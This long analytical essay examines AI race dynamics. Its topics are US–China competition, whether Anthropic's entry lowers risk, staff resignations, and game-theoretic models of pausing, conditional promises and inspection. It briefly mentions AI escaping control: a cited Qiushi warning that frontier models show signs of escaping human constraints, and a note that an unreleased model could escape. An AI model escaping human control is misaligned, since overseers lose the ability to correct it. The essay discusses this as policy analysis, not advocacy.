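In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the danger of talking about an AI race from the danger of running one. Talk alone can make rivals suspicious and cooperation harder. An actual race adds pressure to neglect safety and governance, and a greater risk of conflict. They acknowledge that the language partly reflected real changes, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. They also ask what researchers can do in response.

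American fears grew after China published that plan in 2017. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, describes how companies used those fears. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

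People close to effective altruism also helped bring the idea into government. Transformer connects the October 2022 export controls to several officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two of the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

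The controls are the clearest example of the second step in the spiral. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that the controls and earlier restrictions under President Trump had sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese state. Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a priority and now runs what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to achieve it. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41%.

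China had set itself ambitious targets for chips in 2014, so this race was not created from nothing. The controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term, as intended, but Chan expects them to speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Washington may therefore have weakened its rival for now while making it more independent later.

Talk of a race could itself weaken the people most likely to support restraint. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Trump administration's new AI plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is only one remark, reported by an American researcher who was there.

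### Is China racing?

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They found that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that China's leaders had not made it a national goal, and that nobody had seen signs of a huge state project to build it. They concluded that the real race was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a US–China race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

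Official policy mostly supports them. China's main programme, AI+, aims to spread AI through industries and public services, and Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Even this promise is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean AI with many uses. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

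Spending also suggests that China is not in a hurry. Alibaba, one of China's largest investors in AI, plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or less than $18 billion a year. Chan reported in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, an average of more than $160 billion each. Low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition, since Chinese companies have less capital and can't freely buy the best chips. But a government in a hurry would have concentrated the chips it had, and ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* noted in early 2025 that China was adding an estimated million AI chips a year and scattering them among small, underused clusters.

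The companies are more ambitious than the state. Thompson reports that people are becoming less sure that China isn't pursuing AGI. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he was committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believe. He also thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were pursuing self-improving systems to close the gap with Anthropic. By November, the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

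Some Chinese commentators now make the same argument about the United States that Americans make about China. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford*, reported one academic's warning that China must overhaul how it innovates or see its power decline. Xi Jinping has publicly taken the opposite line, saying in a July speech quoted in 新华社's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo. Such speeches are easy to make, and a government that was racing might make them too.

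A warning from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is more informative because it is less positive about the technology. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on the journal's website, 求是网, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival. The LessWrong post notes that the journal did not call for slowing down and may not have been announcing a change of policy. Still, the warning suggests that part of the Chinese establishment sees superintelligence as dangerous as well as desirable.

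By late 2026, the best evidence was that some Chinese companies were trying to reach AGI with far less computing power than their American rivals, while the Chinese government cared more about putting AI to use. This supports premise 1 somewhat, but gives little support to the idea that China would reach AGI soon if American companies slowed down and gave it less to copy. The absence of a state project is also less reassuring than it seems, because the American companies began racing without one.

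### Rivals who need no provocation

The competition might have grown just as fierce without any false beliefs about China. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is interested in AGI because wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AGI could become the largest industry. That motive doesn't depend on what the Americans are doing. American companies share it, and they are also competing with one another. Four companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, roughly 2% of American output, though not all of it is for frontier AI. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year.

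In some cases, national pride also came first. China announced its goal of leading the world in AI five years before the export controls of 2022. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing more often claim that China would race anyway than that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China. Their claim that China would race anyway is partly right, at least for chips.

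Some rivals really did race. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years after the war. Trusting a rival can also be dangerous. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviets assumed that the Americans would cheat, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield counts this as another race based on a mistake. It was, but premise 4 was also true in this case. The United States held back and the Soviet Union didn't, because it had no way to check that the Americans had stopped.

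If companies would compete for profit and pride anyway, a false belief about China may do most of its harm by weakening governments, the only bodies that can slow all their companies at once. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The belief may sometimes be only an excuse. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI. His adviser David Sacks later cited DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that Trump had been right, but R1 was released the same day, so it can hardly have been the reason for the decision.

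### Telling belief from incentives

The two explanations predict different behaviour.

| Event | If belief drives the race | If incentives drive it |
|---|---|---|
| A country learns that its rival is not racing | It slows down | It continues and gives another reason |
| One country speeds up | The other soon follows in the same field | The other keeps to its own plans |
| Inspectors confirm that a rival is holding back | It holds back too | It takes the lead |
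| Leaders explain themselves in private | They talk about the rival | They talk about profit, prestige or the technology |

On the first row, the historical evidence favours incentives, or at least inertia, since the United States did not stop its bomb project in 1944 or its missile programme in 1961. Similarly, several of President Trump's officials rejected the idea that AGI was close, which had been a main reason for racing China to it, but his administration continued the race and redefined victory as a world that runs on American technology.

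The case for belief is stronger in the second and fourth rows. China's chip programme accelerated after American restrictions, and the private emails that led to OpenAI were about stopping Google from being first. The cause can also differ within one race, with fear starting a project and money sustaining it. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund after publishing his essays on the race. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and by 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. Investors who have bet on a race have a reason to want it to continue, whether or not the original fear was justified.

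The third row would be the most revealing, because only it tests premise 4 directly. Neither the United States nor China has yet run that test by letting the other's inspectors into its data centres.

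## Does a more careful developer lower the risk by joining?

Even if rivals will race regardless, a careful developer lowers the risk by joining only if it would be safer than the companies it might beat (premise 3) and doesn't make them much more reckless (premise 5). Anthropic is the main test case, because its founders entered the race on the reasoning that joining would lower the risk, and its leaders still defend the decision.

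### A worked example

Suppose two developers are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and each would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it won. The overall risk is 30%. If a third developer with a 20% risk joins and all three are equally likely to win, the overall risk falls to (30 + 30 + 20)/3, or about 27%.

But the newcomer may also make the other two hurry. If the risk from each of them rises to 35%, the overall risk is (35 + 35 + 20)/3 = 30%, the same as before the newcomer joined, even though the newcomer is still by far the safest of the three.

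More generally, let *w* be the newcomer's chance of winning, *g* the number of percentage points by which it is safer than the others were before it joined, and *h* the number of points it adds to their risk. Joining lowers the overall risk only if

*h* < *g* × *w*/(1 − *w*).

The table shows how many points the newcomer can add to its rivals' risk before joining does more harm than good.

| Newcomer's chance of winning | 10 points safer | 5 points safer | 1 point safer |
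|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| One third | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 1 |

A newcomer that probably won't win has little chance to do good by winning, so provoking its rivals even slightly cancels the benefit. A strong newcomer can provoke them more before the benefit is gone, but it also gives them more reason to hurry. Competition may also lower the newcomer's own standards. If its risk rose from 20% to 25% while the others' rose to 35%, the overall risk would be about 32%, worse than if it had stayed out. If instead its risk stayed at 20% and the others copied its precautions, lowering their risk to 25%, the overall risk would be about 23%.

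All this assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that every developer eventually releases a superintelligence, and that each one can independently cause a disaster. Two developers with a 30% risk each then create a total risk of 51%, and a third with a 20% risk raises it to 61%. The newcomer would lower the total only if its entry also brought each rival's risk below about 22%. The example also ignores that a faster race leaves less time for research and regulation, even if the risk of each system stays the same.

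### How joining could help

A more careful developer could lower the risk most directly by winning the race in place of a less careful one. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would make winning much less useful for safety.

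A frontier developer can also do safety research on the strongest models. Amodei adds that carefully built systems may be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. But researchers don't have to work for the developer to study its models. Anthropic has begun to host outside evaluators with access like that of employees. These evaluators still depend on a company that will let them in, so their access weakens the case for joining the race but doesn't remove it.

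Another benefit is a say in policy. CA23, who opposes Anthropic's strategy overall, concedes that commercial success is extremely useful for political influence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), covers an October 2026 exchange in which Amodei answered Nathan Calvin, a critic who scrutinises AI companies. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. Calvin's complaints included a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Political influence improves safety only if the company uses it for that purpose, and its commercial interests will sometimes conflict with safety.

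### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes the race to the top will make its rivals safer too, through competition. As Amodei described it in November 2026, Anthropic publishes its technical safety methods, which other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages rivals to match those practices. It also publishes detailed risk analyses, which help the public oversee the industry.

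Amodei's main example is recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, X. When such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

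Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this example but cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise X whether or not it influenced them. Rivals may therefore get a false idea of what recruits want, though he thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

The mechanism should work best for practices that take little money or time. A rival will copy a practice if losing recruits and customers would hurt it more than adopting the practice would. Writing a report on a new model's dangers takes some staff time, and avoiding the loss of a few good candidates could justify that. Delaying the model for six months could cost the company billions of dollars and make it lose its place in the race. Better recruiting probably wouldn't justify that, so long delays are unlikely to spread this way. They are also the practice that a close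 race makes hardest to adopt.

Amodei acknowledges that the leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though in his reply to Calvin he had called the forces behind it "hugely more effective" at the frontier.

Mowshowitz responds to the concession in the footnote. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws other companies into both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he sees this as a bad tradeoff, especially if a company can set an example from second place.

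Whether it is better to lead or to be in second place depends on quantities that neither of them estimates. Suppose Anthropic could lower its rivals' risk by 3 points from second place without hurrying them. From the lead, it could lower their risk by 5 points through its example but would add 4 by making them hurry, for a net reduction of 1 point. The rivals would then be safer with Anthropic in second place. But a company in second place is less likely to win, which matters if it is much more careful than the leader.

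### How joining could harm

A newcomer adds a competitor, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms put less into safety when more of them share the same resources. A newcomer may also bring resources that the race would not otherwise have had. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic, as Mowshowitz summarises them, include its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. Some of that money would have gone to rivals if Anthropic had never existed, so only part of it is new to the race.

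Many engineers at a careful company would otherwise have worked for a less careful one, but some would have stayed out of frontier development altogether because of their scruples. A reputation for safety brings these people into the race. It can also draw safety-minded staff away from a rival. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and if they had been making OpenAI more careful, their departure raised the risk from OpenAI even before Anthropic built anything.

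Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and quit in the summer of 2026. Zarkesh (2026) argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier forward, helping Chinese companies that trained their models on its outputs, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. Every strong model also shows investors and rivals that such a model is possible, which makes the next one easier to fund.

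Joining also gives others a respectable reason to do the same. In *Bengio*, an open letter to researchers, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) writes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy AI morally. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with distrust of an existing developer, and each gave later founders another company to distrust. Musk, for example, founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI.

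### What the record shows

Some safety practices appeared at one company first and at others later. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. CA23 says Anthropic "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' practices, meaning that those practices would have been worse without Anthropic.

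The order of events fits that view but doesn't establish it. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and independent researchers were urging companies to adopt such frameworks. OpenAI and Google might well have written theirs anyway.

More than one company also loosened its rules. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic made its promises to delay depend on what competitors did. Nothing shows that Anthropic was copying OpenAI, but if similar timing counts as evidence for a race to the top, it should also count as evidence for a race to the bottom.

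Competition has also affected releases. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If the report is right, Anthropic's existence hastened the launch even though the company was holding back the first version of Claude and trying not to speed anything up. But several companies had similar technology, so a popular chatbot would probably have appeared before long without Anthropic.

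Zarkesh blames competitive pressure for two policy changes at Anthropic. The company dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and it reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI provider doesn't keep its business customers' data. Zarkesh counts the reversal as a retreat on safety, presumably because retained data helps a provider detect misuse.

Amodei answers such criticism with a list of choices that were good for safety and costly for Anthropic. They include delaying the release of its Mythos model, filtering out requests that might help someone make biological weapons, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The list is reasonable evidence for premise 3, because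 a company that cared only about winning would have made fewer such choices. It is much weaker evidence for premise 5, since Anthropic can make sacrifices while its rivals go faster.

Even premise 3 is better supported for today's models than for superintelligence. CA23 considers it obvious that Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary use than OpenAI's. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one (in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, the most careful developer may be only slightly safer than the rest. Suppose it has a one-third chance of winning, and its risk is one percentage point lower than its rivals' would be if it stayed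 out. Joining would then lower the overall risk only if it raised the rivals' risk by less than half a point.

The evidence for any causal claim about Anthropic's overall effect is weak. Nobody can observe what would have happened if its founders had stayed at OpenAI or gone into government, and most accounts come from executives or former employees, who have their own decisions to justify. The record makes it plausible that Anthropic both spread some safety practices and sped up its rivals, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

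### Should safety-minded people work there?

Employees face a smaller version of the company's choice. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan reports that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

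Coxon objected mainly because he expected that pressure to race would force Anthropic to cut corners later. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that Coxon had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though Coxon had worked there for only four months.

Two senior colleagues who were still at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

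Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's worst partly through luck.

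On 8 October Bengio called on people who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He acknowledged reasons to stay, chiefly access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which employees accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to hire such people, so he has an interest in their leaving.

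Others have instead joined a developer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, which is hard to do from outside because only the developer decides how to train its model.

Whether leaving a developer lowers the risk probably depends on the job. Coxon and Zarkesh worked on making models more capable, so their departures took some effort out of the race, at least until someone replaced them. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses part of what made it more careful. Benton's move may still be worthwhile if outside evaluation puts pressure on every developer, since research inside Anthropic mainly improves Anthropic.

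The effect of resigning also depends on how many people leave. If only the most worried fifth of the staff followed Bengio's advice, the companies could carry on with a less cautious workforce, but they would have to slow down if most of the best researchers left together. A resignation can also inform the public, which quiet work inside a company can't do. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Mills. It drew attention partly because such departures from Anthropic were rare, so later ones may have less effect.

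### Why everyone thinks they are the careful one

A developer can honestly overrate its own care. Its staff know their own intentions and precautions in detail, but they see rivals mostly through products and scandals. They also chose their employer. Someone who thinks OpenAI is more responsible than Anthropic is less likely to work at Anthropic, so each company ends up with staff who think well of it. Premise 3 is also subject to the unilateralist's curse when companies are founded. If many groups consider entering the race and only those that believe they would be unusually safe do so, the groups that most overestimate themselves are especially likely to enter.

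Zarkesh says Anthropic also has an incentive to keep distrusting others, because that distrust is largely how it justifies pushing the frontier. The more charitably it views OpenAI, the harder its own acceleration is to defend. Employees who think of themselves as altruists feel this pressure too, because a kinder view of competitors would mean that their own work may have done harm. Zarkesh recognised the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. Coxon similarly told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pushing ahead.

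People who resign also have decisions to defend, so their accounts aren't neutral. But Bengio says much the same about himself, and his admission is unflattering. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm.

A developer that believes in its own good intentions can also use them to excuse ordinary ambition. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic feels free to favour its own business aggressively because it believes in its commitment to safety.

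The sums involved make impartial judgement harder. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. At $2 trillion, an employee who owned a thousandth of one percent of Anthropic would hold shares worth $20 million. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but doesn't show that he was right. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

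Money doesn't seem to have made these employees deny the danger. Marks wrote that more senior people tend to be more concerned. A financial interest may instead influence how employees answer the less painful question of who should build AI. An employee can sincerely put P(doom) above 10% and still be too quick to conclude that the world needs their company to stay ahead.

Status works in a similar way. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at Anthropic three years earlier. He says it has since spread through the San Francisco Bay Area, along with rumours of huge funding rounds and gossip about inner circles. Someone who leaves a frontier company may lose friends, influence and the feeling of being close to history, as well as pay.

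A developer's confidence in its own care is therefore weak evidence that it is more careful than its rivals, and outsiders with full access should make the comparison. A particular company may still be right about itself, since one of them must be the most careful. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because one would do it more safely than the competition, or whether being paid billions changes the answer. But So8res says that anyone who takes on that task also takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

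The bias makes that duty harder to carry out. Almost any agreement to slow down would favour some companies over others and require them to trust one another's good faith. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic would struggle to trust its rivals, or to support a rule that made it lose its position, and that even Anthropic might be unable to tell its reasonable objections from those that come from its competitive interests.

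## When can self-interested rivals slow down together?

Companies that distrust one another could still slow down together if each expected to gain from it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. In that paper and a later one, they work out when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

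### Two firms and a moving safety line

The later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, contains a model with four parts:

1. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed.
2. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
3. There is no danger until the leading firm's capability passes the level of safety. After that, a disaster can strike at any moment, and it would end both firms' profits permanently.
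4. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race until they reach the safety line, then move forward with the line at speed *g*. If they are slightly past the line, they pause until it catches up. If they are far past it, they keep racing because waiting would take too long. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up and the leader chooses when to stop and wait, so seeing the firm that is behind race doesn't prove that restraint has failed.

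Suppose the hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. A hazard of 0.02 a month means roughly a 2% chance of disaster in the next month and a 21% chance over a year. Both firms start on the safety line with a profit of 1 a month and discount future profits at a rate *r*.

- If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β but may end at any time, so each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).
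- If both pace, profits grow at only *g*(α − β) but are safe, so each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the growth they give up. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, the hazard must be at least 0.02 a month for them to prefer pacing. Firms that count only their own profits would therefore accept up to about a one in five chance of ruin each year rather than slow down.

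This condition compares two outcomes but doesn't show that either is an equilibrium. With a constant hazard, the paper gives two cutoffs that determine which outcomes are equilibria. Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms on the safety line cannot keep pacing, because either could do better by racing, whatever the other did. Above (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would sometimes slow down even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

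The lower cutoff equals the threshold in the payoff condition. The upper cutoff exceeds it because a leader that slows down alone gives up capability growth without slowing its rival. The table uses α = 0.10, β = 0.06, *r* = 0.06 and *g* = 0.5, which put the cutoffs at 0.02 and 0.05.

| Monthly hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33 | 25 | Racing only |
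| 0.025 | 22 | 25 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.04 | 17 | 25 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 12.5 | 25 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. The paper gives an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down. If its rival follows the pacing strategy, both end up permanently safe. If its rival always races, the leader gets about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start. The leader in this example therefore risks little by testing its rival's intentions, but it would risk more in a market where a small lead brought large profits.

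Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. The model makes pacing easier by assuming that safety improves without any spending and that no third firm can enter, but harder by assuming that companies care only about lost profits.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Companies use their newest AI systems internally before releasing them. In another version of the model, a firm deploys its advances after a fixed lag and its rival can't see them until then, so the firm can build a lasting lead before the rival responds.

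The lag matters only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. With the numbers in the table, pacing can last at a hazard of 0.025 only if the lag is about four months or less, and at 0.04 only if it is 23 months or less. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness would sustain pacing, and if it is above the upper one, pacing can last however long the lag is.

This version probably understates the problem, because unreleased models pose no danger in it. In reality, an unreleased model could escape or speed up the research that produces its successor.

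### What stops companies from slowing down

Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In the model of three racing companies described earlier, a company accepts one more month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. That figure has three parts:

- **Discounting** contributes 0.0025, because companies prefer to have their profits sooner.
- **Harm to others** contributes 0.005. Each company bears only a third of the danger its speed adds, so it demands three times the reduction that discounting alone would require.
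- **The contest** contributes 0.075, because a month's head start improves a company's chance of winning the market.

A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would leave only the first part. It would be close to a halt, cutting capability research's share of computing power from 50% to 0.06%. AI would still advance, because Gan assumes total computing power doubles every six months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 6%, or to 4% if the companies also raised safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%. A rule that could delay the final milestone by at most a year would leave the chance at 47%.

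Removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39% if each company already bears the full danger of its own research. The average of these two figures is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the average falls to 44%, and harm to others becomes a larger obstacle than the contest.

One company acting alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. In this example, premise 4, that our restraint would not make the rival hold back, is partly false, but the rivals hold back far too little to make the race safe.

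Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, even if it becomes law, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much from going faster. The audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety work. But in the model, if every company raised safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because the companies would respond by racing harder.

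The two models give different results on voluntary restraint largely because they allow companies different actions. In Gan's model, each company chooses one level of research and keeps to it, so none can threaten to speed up if another does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms continuously watch and respond to each other, so the threat that rivals will speed up can hold each firm back. Real companies also respond to each other, but they see only part of what their rivals are doing. The Accord might therefore support restraint indirectly if its auditors revealed how far each company's unreleased models had advanced, but it doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

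### Promising to slow down if others do

A conditional promise makes restraint less risky because it protects a company from being the only one to hold back. In the stag hunt described earlier, with P(doom) at 20%, pausing while the rival builds was worth −2.6, the worst result. If both sides could make their pause strictly conditional on the other's, the only possible outcomes would be a mutual pause (0) and a mutual race (−1.8). Neither side would then need to meet that example's threshold of 44% confidence that the other would pause.

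Each side may wait for the other to stop first. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. If they learn of it somewhat faster, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but each firm would prefer to stop second.

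Each firm may also suspect that the other is irrational and will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and better information can at first make matters worse. With faster detection, a firm loses less by continuing until its rival has stopped, so neither wants to go first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

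A conditional promise should therefore include a common starting date, or a series of small steps that each side can check before taking the next. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise would also need penalties for breaking it, as a treaty would.

### Inspectors and a shrinking window

Inspectors reduce the gain from cheating. When an evaluator works inside a company and reports on its unreleased models, the company has less time to race before others notice. METR already does this kind of work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that a company could benefit from committing to such openness, because its rivals would then have less reason to speed up.

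In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much inspection a pause between countries would need. A country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and nobody responds in time. If the other country has a probability *p* of catching it in time, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, so complying is better once *p* reaches about 32%. At the start of a pause, even inspectors who took 31 months on average to find a violation would meet that threshold.

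That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement also weakens with age. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner:

| Time since the pause began | Time a secret project needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months |

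As this window shrinks, inspectors must work faster, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the necessary inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of inspection extends this limit from 18.9 to 31.8 months. Having both countries do the same verified safety research extends it from 18.9 to 25.5 months. Doubling the cost of inspection rules out an agreement from the start. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would exceed all these limits, unless inspection became much cheaper or the countries also stopped adding computing power.

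Gan assumed the payoffs, so the months are illustrative. The results also depend on what happens after one country finishes. A two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to build AI that surpasses human experts can then end the danger from both projects. If the other country continues its own dangerous project, the chance after the same pause is 79%. A pause without shared safety research or some plan for what follows might only postpone the danger.

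The same model can be used to estimate how long a leader could pause alone. A follower learns partly by copying the leader, so if the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up. Gan therefore estimates that a country with a six-month lead could pause for about twelve months before its rival catches up, using a catch-up time proposed by the AI Futures Project.

### Monitoring chips and data centres

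Limits on chips restrict what a rival can do, whatever it wants. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that people in the industry keep building partly because "If we don't do it, somebody else will". He thought the race could be stopped, because it could not continue at anything like its present pace if no one could obtain huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. This contradicts premise 1 of the race argument, that somebody will build the technology soon whatever we do.

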